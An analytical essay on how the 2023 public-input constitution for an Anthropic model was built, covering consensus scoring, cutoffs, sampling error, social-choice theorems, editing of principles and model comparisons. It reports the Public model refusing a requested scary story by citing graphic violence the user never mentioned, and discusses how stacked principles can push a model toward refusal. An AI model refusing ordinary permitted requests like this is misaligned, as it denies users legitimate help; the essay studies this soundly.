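Scores as close as those of X and Y were probably common in 2023. Half of the 275 statements scored between 0.70 and 0.96, so the average gap between adjacent scores in that range was only about 0.002. Small changes in the groups could easily have reordered many of these statements. Most such reorderings would not affect the constitution, since a statement's rank matters only if the statement crosses the cutoff.

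### Contested questions

The team left out both opposing seed statements on the common good and individual liberty, so the constitution has no principle on which of the two should come first.

GAC usually has this effect when the groups are divided. Suppose that 80% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one prefer the common good, and that everyone else prefers individual liberty. About 62% of participants overall then prefer the common good, but that view's GAC is only 0.24, and the opposite view's is 0.14. Both are far below 0.723, the lowest score of any statement that got in. This can happen even when the groups agree with each other, since a view with 75% support in both scores only 0.56.

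There is a good argument for leaving such questions open, because a constitution that adopted the 62% view would train the model against the wishes of more than a third of participants, many of whom may care deeply about the matter. But users will still ask the model about taxes, vaccination and gun laws, and its answers will then depend on its other training, which the developer controls. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model, and think choosing them will need "much more human input and care".

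The Public constitution endorses both values separately. Principle 45 favours the response that most encourages "the common good between humans", and principle 75 favours the one that most respects human autonomy. Participants supported each value when they didn't have to choose between them. The constitution therefore gives no guidance when the two conflict.

Small and colleagues found the same pattern in Taiwan. Opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but they accepted that taxi services could improve. The two groups disagreed about whether Uber drivers were safer, but both considered safety a top priority. Small and colleagues see this as a strength of Polis, since participants could discover common ground that a fixed questionnaire would have missed. Some of this common ground was specific, such as requiring drivers to have liability insurance.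 However, agreement that safety matters would not have helped a regulator decide whether to let Uber operate.

This affects how much weight to give the low polarisation in 2023. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation in AI development "could potentially transcend partisan divides". Their median polarisation index covers all 275 statements, including those that failed, so the high level of agreement is not just a product of the selection rule. But Huang and colleagues also point out that people can agree on a general principle and disagree about how to apply it. Few people of any party would object to an honest, respectful or unbiased chatbot, but they might object to what the other party considers unbiased.

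A reader of the finished list also can't tell why a subject is missing. One rejected statement opposed training AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. A seed about prioritising marginalised communities and another about correcting historical injustices also failed. Participants may have been divided on these issues, or unsure, or in favour of a more moderate version that nobody proposed. The published votes would help distinguish these cases.

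The Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, accepts in *Criticisms of the Methodology* that it is fair to ask whether the software is meant to measure public opinion or to help people reach agreement. To develop consensus, it makes sense to set aside questions on which people disagree and work on the rest, but a survey that left those questions out would give a misleading picture of opinion. Anthropic and CIP wanted to know what the public thinks, which is closer to the purpose of a survey, but they selected statements with a score designed to find common ground.

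### Positive and negative wording

GAC counts shared agreement with a statement but not shared opposition to it. Suppose that in each of two groups, 5% of people agree with a statement and 95% disagree. The groups are as united as they would be if the percentages were reversed, but the statement scores 0.0025 instead of 0.90. It drops out, and the constitution doesn't reflect the groups' shared opposition.

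One participant proposed that "AI should have emotion", and the statement failed because overall agreement was low. Anthropic's constitution has a principle that favours responses which avoid implying that an AI system has "any desire or emotion", and the Public constitution does not. This difference does not necessarily mean that the public was less concerned about the issue than Anthropic was. If somebody had proposed that AI should *not* have emotion, participants might have approved it, and the two constitutions might then have agreed.

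The published scores limit how much the exercise could have lost in this way. Let p and q be a statement's approval rates in the two groups, and suppose, generously, that everyone who didn't agree with it, including those who passed, would have agreed with its opposite. The opposite would then score (1 − p)(1 − q). The lowest GAC of any statement was 0.04, so pq was always at least about 0.04. The opposite's score is then highest, at about 0.64, when both groups approve of the original at 20%, so no reversed statement would have reached 0.723.

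The calculation depends on people responding consistently to both versions, which they don't always do. Some survey respondents tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, a habit known as acquiescence. A few participants might have agreed both that AI should have emotion and that it shouldn't, which would have raised the negative version's score. A convener with a lower cutoff would also lose more. At a cutoff of 0.5, for example, the opposite of a statement with 25% approval in both groups could get in, with a score of 0.56.

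Disagreement with a statement also doesn't always mean support for its opposite. Participants rejected the statement that "AI should be an ordained minister", but few of them would have wanted a principle forbidding it. Some of those who voted against AI emotions may have thought the idea was impossible or meaningless. A closely related seed statement, that the AI should not act as if it had an identity like a human's, also failed. But the public did approve the principle against one particular emotion, jealousy towards humans.

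The rule does not favor positive sentences in general. "AI should not lie" can score as highly as "The AI should tell the truth", and many of the 75 principles concern things to avoid. But a popular opinion can score well only if somebody has written a statement that expresses it. People usually do this. In Gelauff's Polis conversations, 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement. The rule is most likely to miss opinions so widely shared that nobody thinks to state them until someone proposes the opposite.

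A convener could find these opinions by multiplying the share of each group that disagrees with a statement. Small and colleagues' formula works for any kind of vote, and Polis already uses it for both agreement and disagreement when it chooses statements to represent each group. The convener could then reverse the most widely rejected statements and add them to the conversation to see whether participants support the opposite view. This would have to happen while voting is still open, because recalculating the old votes can't show how people would have responded to the new wording.

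## Where the cutoff falls

GAC ranks the statements but doesn't determine how many become principles. Anthropic and CIP derived that cutoff from a document that no participant had written or voted on.

### The 95-idea rule

The team counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's Standard constitution. Several of its 58 principles contain more than one idea, and some ideas appear in more than one principle. The team then admitted public statements, starting from the highest GAC, until these also contained 95 distinct ideas, which put the cutoff at a GAC of 0.723. Judging by the merges listed in the paper's appendix, about 112 of the 275 statements (41%) met the cutoff.

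Huang and colleagues chose this rule partly because they thought training was more likely to succeed with a text similar in length and density to the Standard constitution, which already worked with their unmodified training algorithms. They also wanted the two constitutions and the resulting models to be comparable. They concede that there was no "true" reference point for the cutoff.

Both reasons make sense for an experiment comparing two constitutions, but neither concerns how much agreement a principle should need before a developer trains a model on it. If Anthropic's employees had put only 60 ideas into their constitution, the public constitution would have been shorter, even with the same votes.

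In the blog post, Huang and colleagues instead write that they kept all the statements that passed "a threshold of consensus within both groups". That threshold followed from the count of ideas, though a reader would probably conclude that the team had first decided how much agreement was enough. The description is still accurate in that a statement with a GAC of 0.723 must have at least 72.3% approval in each group, since approval can't exceed 100%. If the groups approve equally, it needs 85% in both.

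Besides a different threshold, the paper mentions matching the Standard constitution's number of principles instead of its number of ideas, which would have cut the public's list from 75 principles to 58. The public's list is longer because its principles contain fewer ideas each, about 1.3 compared with 1.6 in the Standard constitution.

The paper's other alternative, keeping every statement and weighting it, would have removed the cutoff. The training process could draw each principle with a probability proportional to its GAC. The top statement, at 0.96, would then come up 24 times as often as the bottom one, at 0.04. Statements at 0.71 and 0.73 would come up almost equally often, so a small difference in score would never decide whether an idea was included.

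But unpopular statements would keep a lot of influence. The roughly 163 statements that failed in 2023 would together receive 39% to 54% of the draws, depending on how far above the cutoff the successful ones scored. The constitution would also contain both opposing statements on the common good and individual liberty. A convener could reduce this problem with steeper weights, but would then have to justify the steepness instead of the cutoff.

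### A cutoff in the crowded middle

Some very unpopular statements pulled the mean GAC (0.64) below the median (0.70). Most statements had scores close together near the top of the range, and the cutoff fell among them.

If about 112 statements got in, about 25 more scored between the median of 0.70 and the cutoff, which was only about 0.02 higher. Lowering the cutoff to the median would therefore have admitted roughly a fifth more statements. The 137 statements in the lower half are spread between 0.04 and 0.70, so moving a cutoff by 0.02 there would typically affect about four.

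The effect on the finished constitution would be smaller than it looks from these numbers, since some of the 25 statements probably repeat ideas that were already included. But any that express a new idea were left out by a very small margin. The finished text also doesn't show which of its 75 principles were only narrowly included.

### Sampling error at the cutoff

Each participant voted on only about one statement in seven, so the scores also depend on which participants happened to see each statement.

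The 275 statements received at most 139 votes each on average. If the votes divided between the groups in proportion to their size, about 90 came from the larger group and 49 from the smaller one. Suppose that the statement has 85% approval in both groups, so that its GAC is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. The standard errors of the two approval rates are then:

- larger group: √(0.85 × 0.15 / 90) ≈ 0.038
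- smaller group: √(0.85 × 0.15 / 49) ≈ 0.051

The standard error of the product is about 0.85 × √(0.038² + 0.051²), or 0.054, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.83. The interval contains both the mean and the median of all the scores, so the votes can't reliably separate a borderline statement from an average one.

The same method gives the chance that a statement gets in, depending on the score it would have received with unlimited votes:

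| Underlying GAC | Chance of scoring at least 0.723 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 2% |
| 0.65 | 10% |
| 0.70 | 34% |
| 0.75 | 70% |
| 0.80 | 94% |
| 0.85 | over 99% |

Statements with very broad support were reliably included, and those well below the cutoff had little chance. Between about 0.65 and 0.80, inclusion depended considerably on luck.

The calculation assumes that every statement was shown equally often, that each vote is like a random draw from its group, and that the groups are correct. Weighted routing probably violated the first assumption by showing popular statements more often. Uncertainty about the groups would widen the interval. The published data contain the actual votes on each statement, so anyone could replace these averages with exact figures.

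The uncertainty remains even if the constitution claims to represent only the people who took part. Estimating how those participants would have voted on everything gives an interval of about 0.62 to 0.82.

The convener could reduce the uncertainty near the cutoff by admitting the clear successes after the first round and holding a second round on the borderline statements, where more votes could change the result. If this round had as many votes as the first, nearly every participant could vote on 40 borderline statements. The interval for a statement at the cutoff would then shrink to about 0.68 to 0.76 as an estimate for the wider public, and the estimate for the participants themselves would have almost no sampling error.

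### Other kinds of cutoff

Awards committees and employers also have to reduce a long list to a shorter one. *Approval-Based Shortlisting* (Lackner and Maly, 2020) compares rules for doing this when the length of the shortlist isn't fixed in advance. It requires that a candidate never lose to one with a lower score and that candidates with equal scores be treated the same. Rules that meet these conditions can differ only in where they cut off the list. For 275 statements in a given order, there are at most 276 possible results, from no statements to all of them.

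Lackner and Maly use an example with ten voters and eight candidates, whose approval scores are 10, 10, 9, 8, 6, 3, 3 and 0. The table applies some of the rules they discuss to these scores.

| Rule | Candidates admitted |
| --- | --- |
| Only the highest score | 2 |
| Enough candidates to account for over half of all approvals | 3 |
| More than 75% approval | 4 |
| Above-average score | 4 |
| Stop at the first gap of at least two votes | 4 |
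| More than 50% approval | 5 |
| Stop at the largest gap | 5 |

A rule that admits a fixed number of candidates lets the convener choose the length, but it may require breaking ties. Here, a limit of six would force the convener to choose between two candidates with three votes each. Until 2017, the Hugo Awards for science fiction avoided such choices by shortlisting five nominees, or more if some tied for the last place.

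The most important difference is between a fixed level of approval and a fixed number of places. Whether a statement reaches a fixed level depends only on its own votes, while whether it gets one of a fixed number of places also depends on the votes for other statements. Among the eleven rules or families of rules that Lackner and Maly analyse, the fixed percentage is the only one that selects each statement on its own votes alone.

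The 95-idea rule fixes the number of places, so the moderators' decisions also affected statements they didn't remove. Suppose CIP had reworded the statement about reporting crimes instead of rejecting it, and it had then scored 0.80. It would have taken one of the 95 places and could have displaced the lowest-scoring idea in the constitution. Counting ideas instead of statements offers some protection, because an idea that ten people submit in different words still takes only one place.

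A convener can also announce a fixed level before voting and explain it in a sentence. The Baseball Hall of Fame, for instance, admits candidates whom 75% of the voting writers approve. But nobody knows in advance how long the list will be. In 2023, requiring two-thirds approval in each group would have admitted at least half of the 275 statements, and requiring a simple majority would have admitted even more. A convener worried about training on a long constitution might find that unacceptable.

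Requiring a supermajority in each group also differs from setting a cutoff on GAC, even if the two seem equally strict, because under GAC higher approval in one group can make up for lower approval in the other, within limits. A statement with 75% approval in both groups has a GAC of 0.56, so it would have failed in 2023, but it would pass a rule requiring 75% in each group. A statement with 100% approval in one group and 73% in the other has a GAC of 0.73, so it would have passed in 2023 but would fail the 75% rule.

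Lackner and Maly mention the above-average rule but don't study it, because they expect it to admit about half of the candidates, too many for most shortlists. The 2023 cutoff admitted 41%, close to that share. A long list is less of a problem for a constitution than for an award, since a model can train on many principles. But admitting so many means the cutoff mainly removed the less popular statements rather than selecting a small set of favourites.

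### Treating near-ties alike

Lackner and Maly also consider ℓ-stability, a condition that addresses sampling error directly. It requires that two candidates whose scores differ by less than ℓ votes either both get in or both stay out. This seems fair, because a small difference may be due to chance. They suggest choosing ℓ based on how often two equally good candidates would end up that far apart. With 100 voters, the probability that two such candidates differ by 12 or more votes is below 10%.

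The difficulty is that near-ties can form a chain. If A is nearly tied with B, B with C, and so on down the list, the rule must admit either everyone or nobody. Lackner and Maly prove that this can conflict with two very weak requirements, namely that a candidate whom everyone approves must get in and one whom nobody approves must not. A rule can guarantee all three conditions only if

n > (ℓ − 1) × (m − 1)

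where n is the number of voters and m the number of candidates. For 275 statements and 1,002 participants who all vote on everything, the largest possible ℓ is 4. By the method that gave 12 votes for 100 people, chance alone would justify a margin of about 37. A list this long would need roughly 10,000 voters before any rule could guarantee such a margin, and by then the margin needed would have grown to over 100 votes.

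The theorem describes the worst case, so a particular set of scores might still contain a convenient gap. The 2023 scores almost certainly didn't have one near the middle, where statements were on average about 0.001 apart. The scores of two statements with the same underlying GAC at the cutoff would differ by more than 0.05 about half the time. A rule that required a meaningfully wide gap at the cutoff would probably have admitted nearly everything.

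The convener has to accept some statements and reject others even though the votes don't distinguish between them. Choosing the cutoff for reasons unrelated to particular statements, and announcing it in advance, at least prevents anyone from moving it to include a favourite. Huang and colleagues don't say whether they settled on the 95-idea rule before they saw the scores.

### Letting participants draw the line

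A convener could also let participants set the cutoff. The simplest way would be to ask them, before voting opens, what share of people should have to agree with a principle for it to be included, and then use the median answer. Participants would choose the standard without knowing which statements it would favour.

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study which options a society should consent to, given what its members individually find acceptable. In their model, each person assigns a value to every option, sets a threshold, and consents to every option whose value reaches it. A rule then turns these judgements into a set of accepted options, which can be any size.

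Only one kind of rule provably meets four conditions, and it sets a fixed share of consent and accepts every option that reaches it. The first condition is that whether an option is accepted depends only on how people judge that option. The second is that two options get the same treatment if each person values them equally. The third is that it doesn't matter which voter is which, and the fourth is that an additional person's consent never causes an option to be rejected. The 2023 procedure violates the first condition twice, because the opinion groups and the 95 places both made a statement's acceptance depend on votes about other statements.

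This is a good argument for using a fixed share, but it doesn't determine what the share should be. Dong and colleagues say the share depends on the application, and that some decisions might need 90% and others only 40%. Participants' personal thresholds don't settle it either, since they determine who consents to an option, not how many people must consent.

Under a fixed share, scattered objections also count the same as those of a united minority. To protect such minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt a rule by the economist Hervé Moulin that gives every group a veto in proportion to its size. A group with 30% of voters can block an option if none of its members consents to it and they all rank it below the same set of options, which must make up more than 70% of the list. The group can therefore veto only the options it likes least.

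This rule requires no minimum support, so it can accept options that hardly anybody wants. Dong and colleagues therefore propose a second version, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, which compares the number of people who object with the number who consent. If 30 people object to an option and 70 consent, the objectors' strength is 30/70, or 43%, so they can block it if they all prefer only 57% of the options to it. If more than half of the voters object, they can block any option.

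Dong and colleagues tested these rules on five datasets. One contains 319 cases in which people ranked four AI responses to an ethical question and could mark any of them as unacceptable. In 50 of these cases, simple majority approval accepted a response that a minority could have blocked under the proportional veto. In 52 cases, the proportional veto accepted a response that fewer than half of the voters approved. The approval-weighted version did neither in any of the five datasets, as its design guarantees, and it accepted about as many options as majority approval did.

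For a constitution, the main attraction of the approval-weighted rule is that a minority wouldn't depend on a clustering algorithm to identify it. Suppose again that 100 people in the smaller 2023 group reject a statement, but 99% of everyone else approves. The statement's GAC is about 0.73, just high enough for inclusion. Under the approval-weighted rule, the 100 objectors could block the statement if they all preferred the same 248 of the 275 statements to it.

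Nobody can apply this rule to the 2023 votes, however, because Polis doesn't record how much participants like each statement, and most participants never saw most of the list. Another of the paper's principles fits a constitution poorly. It excludes an option when a decisively better one exists, so if everyone consents to some options, only those remain. That makes sense for rival responses to the same question, but unanimous support for a principle about honesty is no reason to drop one about privacy.

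The approval-weighted rule also requires only majority support, far less than the 85% in each group that a typical borderline statement needed in 2023. Dong and colleagues leave open whether a similar rule exists for higher requirements, such as two-thirds. They do show how to raise the requirement by multiplying everyone's veto power, but reaching 85% this way would let a united 5% of participants block a third of the statements.

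## Merging, rewording and applying the principles

Participants voted on all of the roughly 112 statements that met the cutoff. The team then merged and reworded these statements into 75 principles, so participants never voted on the final wording of many of the principles.

### How the team merged statements

Three people merged the statements independently and then resolved their disagreements. An appendix to Huang and colleagues' paper groups roughly 70 statements under 16 themes, such as lawfulness and equality, and shows how they became 34 principles. The other 41 principles each came from a single statement. The table shows three of the merges.

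| Original statements (abridged) | Merged idea | Principle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Be adaptable, accessible and flexible to people with disabilities; be accessible to them; be understanding of them | All of these qualities in one sentence | 14 |
| Never control humans; don't have the ambition to rule or lead humans; don't rule humans | Never control, rule or lead humans, or try to | 7 |
| Encourage the common good; inspire robust peaceful dialogue; help communities flourish together | All three aims in one sentence | 45 |

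The merge on disabilities loses almost nothing, because the three statements express nearly the same idea. The merge on ruling humans changes the meaning slightly. One participant had objected to an AI's ambition, but principle 7 covers only its conduct. Similarly, a statement that AI should not *wish* to eradicate humans was merged into principle 24, which is about threatening humanity or *acting* to eradicate it.

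Participants mentioned an AI's motives at least twice, but the team edited these mentions out. Anthropic's own constitution has several principles on what an AI system wants, including one against any "desire for any kind of power and control". Because of these edits, a reader who compares it with the public constitution might wrongly conclude that the public cared less about motives.

Such changes are hard to avoid when people condense 70 sentences into 34, and another three people would have made different ones. Huang and colleagues don't report how often their three editors disagreed before reaching consensus, which would have directly measured how sensitive this step is. A mistake in the appendix also makes one merge impossible to check. Next to the merged statement on accepting all types of people (principle 55), the appendix lists two statements about asking users for clarification,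 which belong to a different theme.

### How merging changes the weight of an idea

Training draws one principle at a time, so an idea that appears in several principles comes up more often. The team merged similar statements to prevent this. Huang and colleagues argue that people had probably submitted the same ideas without seeing one another's statements, and that this repetition would have given those ideas arbitrary extra weight.

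Without merging, the three statements about disabilities would have made up 3 of 112 principles, or 2.7% of the draws. After merging, they make up 1 of 75, or 1.3%. An idea that only one person submitted, such as creativity, rose from 0.9% to the same 1.3%. Merging therefore halved the weight of an idea that three people had proposed and gave one person's idea about 50% more weight.

Whether merging is fairer depends on whether repeated submissions show that an idea matters to many people. If they do, merging discards useful information. But CIP's moderators removed an unknown number of duplicates before the vote, so the number of surviving versions is a poor measure of how many people had the idea. Merging seems the better choice given these data, though a convener who wanted to give popular ideas more weight could have counted the duplicates before removing them.

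The team also merged some subjects much more thoroughly than others. Nine of the 75 principles mention truth, honesty, facts or misinformation, and only one mentions privacy, so the model applies principles about honesty about nine times as often as the one about privacy. Principles 43 and 44 both oppose misinformation, and a stricter editor would probably have combined them. Even when every principle has equal weight, a subject's influence depends on how many principles the team divided it into.

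Anthropic's own constitution is more repetitive than the public one. The word "harmless" appears in six of its 58 principles, and four consecutive principles concern people from non-Western or less industrialised backgrounds. So the two constitutions differ in how much repetition their editors tolerated, as well as in whose values they express.

### Approval of the parts and of the whole

Dividing a combined statement between principles is safe, since anyone who agreed with the whole statement presumably agreed with each part. For example, one participant wrote that the AI should be objective and should encourage users to look at other sources, and the team divided this between two principles.

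A principle that merges several statements can have less support than each statement had on its own. Suppose the three statements behind principle 45 each had 86% approval. If the same people objected to all three, 86% would support the combined principle. If no one objected to more than one, only 58% would support all of it. If the objections were unrelated, about 64% would.

The true figure is probably nearer the top of this range, because people who favor the common good tend to favor flourishing communities too. The votes can't confirm this. Each participant saw about one statement in seven, so only about three of the 1,002 would have voted on all three statements in any given set. Weighted routing would have raised that number for popular statements, but not enough for a reliable estimate.

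A convener could solve this problem by putting the merged sentences to a short second vote. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which derives constitutions from data on people's reasons and values, similarly recommends that developers treat its constitutions as candidates and check them with the people concerned, because it scores principles those people have never seen.

### From a rule to a comparison

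Participants voted on sentences such as "The AI should not do X", a form the team had found clearer for participants than the training template, "Choose the response that…". The team changed little besides the form when it converted the sentences to that template.

But the template itself turns a rule that an AI can satisfy into a quality that it should maximise. "The AI should admit to flaws" requires candour when there is a flaw to admit. Principle 29 favours whichever response is "most clear about admitting to flaws", so it can reward a response for admitting to more of them.

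Principle 52, "Choose the response that is least scary", shows how much a principle can differ from the statement people agreed with. The appendix doesn't give the original statement, but someone who agrees that AI shouldn't be scary may be thinking of a chatbot that threatens or unsettles people. Because the principle compares responses, it also applies when a user *wants* to be scared, and a polite refusal is less scary than a ghost story.

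The Public model declined to tell the scary story about death, replying that it did not feel comfortable with "graphic depictions of death or violence", which the request had not mentioned. The Standard model began a story about a girl who is home alone and hears a strange noise downstairs. Probably few of the people who voted against scary AI meant to prevent stories like this one.

Principle 52 may not have caused the refusal. It made up only about one in 75 of the principles drawn in training, and others, such as the one on promoting good mental health, could have had the same effect. The Standard model told its story even though its constitution favours the response that would be "most unobjectionable if shared with children". One exchange isn't enough to separate these influences, but the participants' sentence and the training instruction differ in meaning whether or not that difference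 caused the refusal.

Keeping the participants' words therefore doesn't guarantee preserving their meaning. The team could have written "Choose the response that is not needlessly frightening", which is probably closer to most voters' intentions, but it would have had to guess those intentions. A better solution, which Huang and colleagues suggest, is to show participants examples of a model's behaviour so that they can connect a principle with its results. A convener could show people the ghost story and the refusal and ask which they prefer.

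Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, instead had a language model reword 185 statements from several sources, including the 2023 exercise. One prompt put each statement into the form "The assistant should…", and a second turned it into "Choose the response that…". When they checked the results by hand, 88.5% needed no changes. They argue that using a model reduces the influence of researchers' biases. It also makes the step repeatable, so a convener could run it with several models and compare the constitutions. But the model followed the same template, so it would have made the same change from a rule to a comparison.

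Kyrychenko and colleagues also studied whether positive or negative wording works better. They had a small language model choose between pairs of responses according to each principle, and compared its choices with people's choices. The odds of a match were 27% higher for positive principles, such as one favouring the most reliable response, than for negative ones. Agreement averaged about 58%, so the difference was roughly six percentage points.

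This result doesn't show that rewording a negative principle would help, because the positive and negative principles also covered different subjects. Cautions about medical and financial advice were among the worst performers, and their subject may explain this better than their wording. This matters for the 2023 constitution because the team sometimes turned a negative statement into a positive one. "AI should not lie" seems to have become principle 16, which favours the response that is "as truthful as possible".

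### When approved statements contradict each other

The team considered each statement separately, so nothing in the procedure checked whether the approved statements were consistent as a set. Suppose that three groups of equal size vote on three statements about an AI system:

| Group | Protect users from harm | Protecting users requires refusing some requests | Refuse some requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
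| A | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| B | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| C | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Majority | Agree | Agree | Disagree |

Each group's position is consistent. Group A wants protection and accepts the refusals that come with it. Group B also wants protection but thinks warnings would be enough. Group C agrees with A that protection would require refusals, and rejects protection partly for that reason. But a constitution that follows the majority on every line would require the AI to protect users, state that this requires refusals, and forbid refusals, which is a combination of views that nobody in any group holds.

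Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of a defendant who is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge finds a contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no contract, and the third finds both. A majority finds a valid contract and a majority finds a breach, but only one of the three judges finds the defendant liable. The verdict therefore depends on whether the court votes on each condition separately or directly on liability.

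List and Pettit see a general dilemma here. A group can follow the majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its views consistent and sometimes overrule a majority. In the AI example, a convener who wants a consistent text has to overrule two-thirds of the participants on one of the three statements, and the votes don't determine which.

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove that a better voting rule can't fully remove the difficulty. Their theorem applies whenever three or more questions are connected in the way that these are. No rule can then satisfy all of the following conditions:

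- It works for any combination of consistent individual views.
- It always produces a consistent collective view.
- It treats all participants equally.
- When the participants are split between two complete sets of views, it doesn't favour either set in advance.
- It decides each question using only the votes on that question.
- Its result doesn't change if one more person adopts that result as their own view.

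Dietrich and List consider the last two conditions the easiest to give up. It seems reasonable, for instance, to look at people's views on protecting users when deciding whether the AI should refuse requests. But they prove that a rule must satisfy both conditions if nobody is ever to gain by misreporting their views. Giving up either one to obtain consistency therefore creates opportunities for strategic voting.

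The 2023 procedure already broke the condition that the result on each question depends only on the votes on that question, without gaining a guarantee of consistency. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a survey of ways to give the public collective control of AI, says more broadly that the 2023 process offers no formal guarantees and doesn't draw on established results from social choice, the theory of collective decisions.

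In practice, the high cutoff gave considerable protection against approving contradictory statements together. If three statements are contradictory as a set, every consistent person must fail to agree with at least one of them. The shares of people who don't agree with each statement therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one statement has no more than two-thirds approval. Statements in a larger contradictory set can each have higher approval, because the disagreement is spread over more of them. With two opinion groups and a cutoff of 0.723, consistent participants could approve a contradictory set only if it contained at least seven statements, assuming that the measured approval rates are accurate.

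A contradiction that needs seven or more short sentences about chatbots is unlikely. If the convener had required only a simple majority, three sentences would have been enough to produce one. GAC would also have prevented the contradiction in the example, but by leaving the subject out of the constitution. If Polis had identified A, B and C as the opinion groups, each statement would have had a group that unanimously rejected it, so GAC would have excluded them all.

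### Principles that conflict in use

The principles in the Public constitution often favour different responses, though they don't contradict one another outright. Principle 31 favours the most helpful response, and principle 72 favours the one most likely to go along with the conversation "without filter". Principle 57 favours the least harmful response, and principle 66 rules out advice on breaking the law. If a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi, principle 72 favours explaining how, while principle 66 favours declining. The criteria "least scary" and "most creative" conflict whenever somebody asks for a horror story.

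Huang and colleagues left these trade-offs to the model. But training applies one principle at a time, so the same pair of responses can get opposite judgments depending on which principle is drawn, and the preference model learns something like the average of those judgments.

The number of principles on each side influences how the model resolves a conflict. If 12 principles favour refusing a certain kind of request and four favour helping, three-quarters of the relevant draws will favour refusal. If the editors had merged those 12 into four, the draws would have been evenly divided. Human judgements about helpfulness also enter the training, so the count isn't the only influence. But an editor who merges principles to tidy up a list also changes how cautious the model will be, probably without intending to.

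Voting on one statement at a time also leaves out how people judge a constitution as a whole. *Beyond Preferences* compared constitutions made by two automated methods. Participants showed little preference between individual principles from the two methods, but when they saw the complete constitutions, they preferred those from one method on every dimension measured. Their preference seems to have come partly from the combination of principles, which a vote on separate statements can't measure.

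### Whether a different list makes a different model

The 2023 exercise remains useful evidence on this question, although its models are now three years old. Huang and colleagues arrived at their estimate that the two constitutions share about half of their concepts by labelling each principle with a word or two and looking for matches, some of which were debatable. They counted the public's principle on sexual harassment as a borderline match for a general principle against harassing responses, for example. The two models they trained scored as follows:

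| Test | Public model | Standard model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (knowledge and language understanding) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The Elo scores come from people who talked to two models at once and chose the better response, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The scale sets Claude Instant 1.2 at zero. The 22-point difference on harmlessness is only just statistically significant and means people would prefer the Standard model about 53% of the time.

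The paper labels this result inconsistently. Its table of scores calls the measure "harmfulness", while the text calls it "harmlessness" and then concludes that people found the Standard model slightly more *helpful*. Most likely, people found the model slightly more harmless, but if the table's label is right, the result could mean the opposite. The difference is small either way.

The clearest difference was that the Public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of BBQ, the benchmark for stereotyped answers. The improvement was comparatively large on disability, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle on accessibility may explain this. The Public model was also less biased than Claude Instant 1.2 on six of the nine dimensions.

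On a test of how well a model's answers represent the views of US political groups, the Public model scored two to three percentage points lower than the Standard model for every group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions. It was more forthcoming on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landings were real, while the Standard model replied that it had no view.

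*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of how developers give AI systems values, takes the Public model's performance as a sign that alignment can become more democratic and participatory. The results support the modest claim that a developer can train on a public constitution without losing much performance. They don't establish that the public's values reduced the bias, because the constitutions also differed in repetition and in how often they used positive wording, and those differences came largely from editors. Huang and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution, so they can't say how much models trained on the same constitution would vary across random seeds.

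The comparison suggests a rough upper limit on how much changes to the procedure would affect the models. Two constitutions that shared only half of their concepts produced models with similar abilities but noticeable differences in bias and tone. Changing the cutoff or the opinion groups would usually produce constitutions with much more in common, so the models would probably differ less. Testing this would require training models on several constitutions built from the same votes, which Huang and colleagues did not do.

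*C3AI* provides more recent evidence that many changes to a list have little effect. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained one small model on all 58 of Anthropic's principles and another on a subset of 15. They chose the subset with a statistical method that finds principles that tend to favour the same responses and removes the redundant ones. The model trained on 15 principles was better at resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards (0.68 compared with 0.58) and about equally good at refusing misuse (0.69 and 0.70). The two models scored within a percentage point of each other on general knowledge and mathematics.

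Kyrychenko and colleagues also tested whether the models followed each principle, which the 2023 team had not measured. A separate language model compared responses from a trained model and the original model and chose the one that better fitted a given principle. The model trained on all 58 principles won 63% of the comparisons on avoiding aggression, but only 25% on putting humanity's good first. Averaged over all the principles, it won 45.5%, which is less than chance, so by this measure training on the constitution made the responses fit its principles slightly worse.

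The trained models generally did best on specific principles about what to avoid and worst on broad, positive ones. If this holds for other models, it is a concern for the Public constitution, since more than half of its principles encourage good qualities. But the experiment used one small model and a simplified training method that omits the stage in which a model revises its own responses. The judge was also a small model and may have been poor at recognising abstract qualities such as concern for humanity.

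These results suggest that losing a principle often changes the model little, and that including one doesn't guarantee the model will follow it. The choice of principles therefore affects what the convener can truthfully claim about the text more than it affects most of the model's behavior.

### How the method of applying a constitution changes the verdict

Even with a fixed list of principles, which of two responses is judged better can depend on how the principles are combined. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much the method of combining them matters. They took three datasets in which people had chosen between two AI responses and had language models propose principles that would explain the choices. They then applied the same principles to new pairs of responses in several ways. In one, a language model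 read the whole list and chose a response. In another, it judged the pair by each principle separately, and the response with more votes won.

These two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs, where coin-flipping would give 50%. Agreement rose to 78% when the researchers removed weak principles and rewrote vague ones, but more than a fifth of the verdicts still depended on the method. Clifford and colleagues conclude that people should evaluate a constitution together with whatever applies it, because the language model fills gaps in the list with its own preferences.

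The choice of model also matters. When two different models both classed a principle as relevant to a pair of responses, they agreed on which response it favoured about 72% or 73% of the time (the paper gives both figures for the same principles). A single model gave the same answer only 80.5% of the time when the researchers repeated the question. Changing the model therefore adds about eight percentage points of disagreement to the 19.5% that one model produces by itself.

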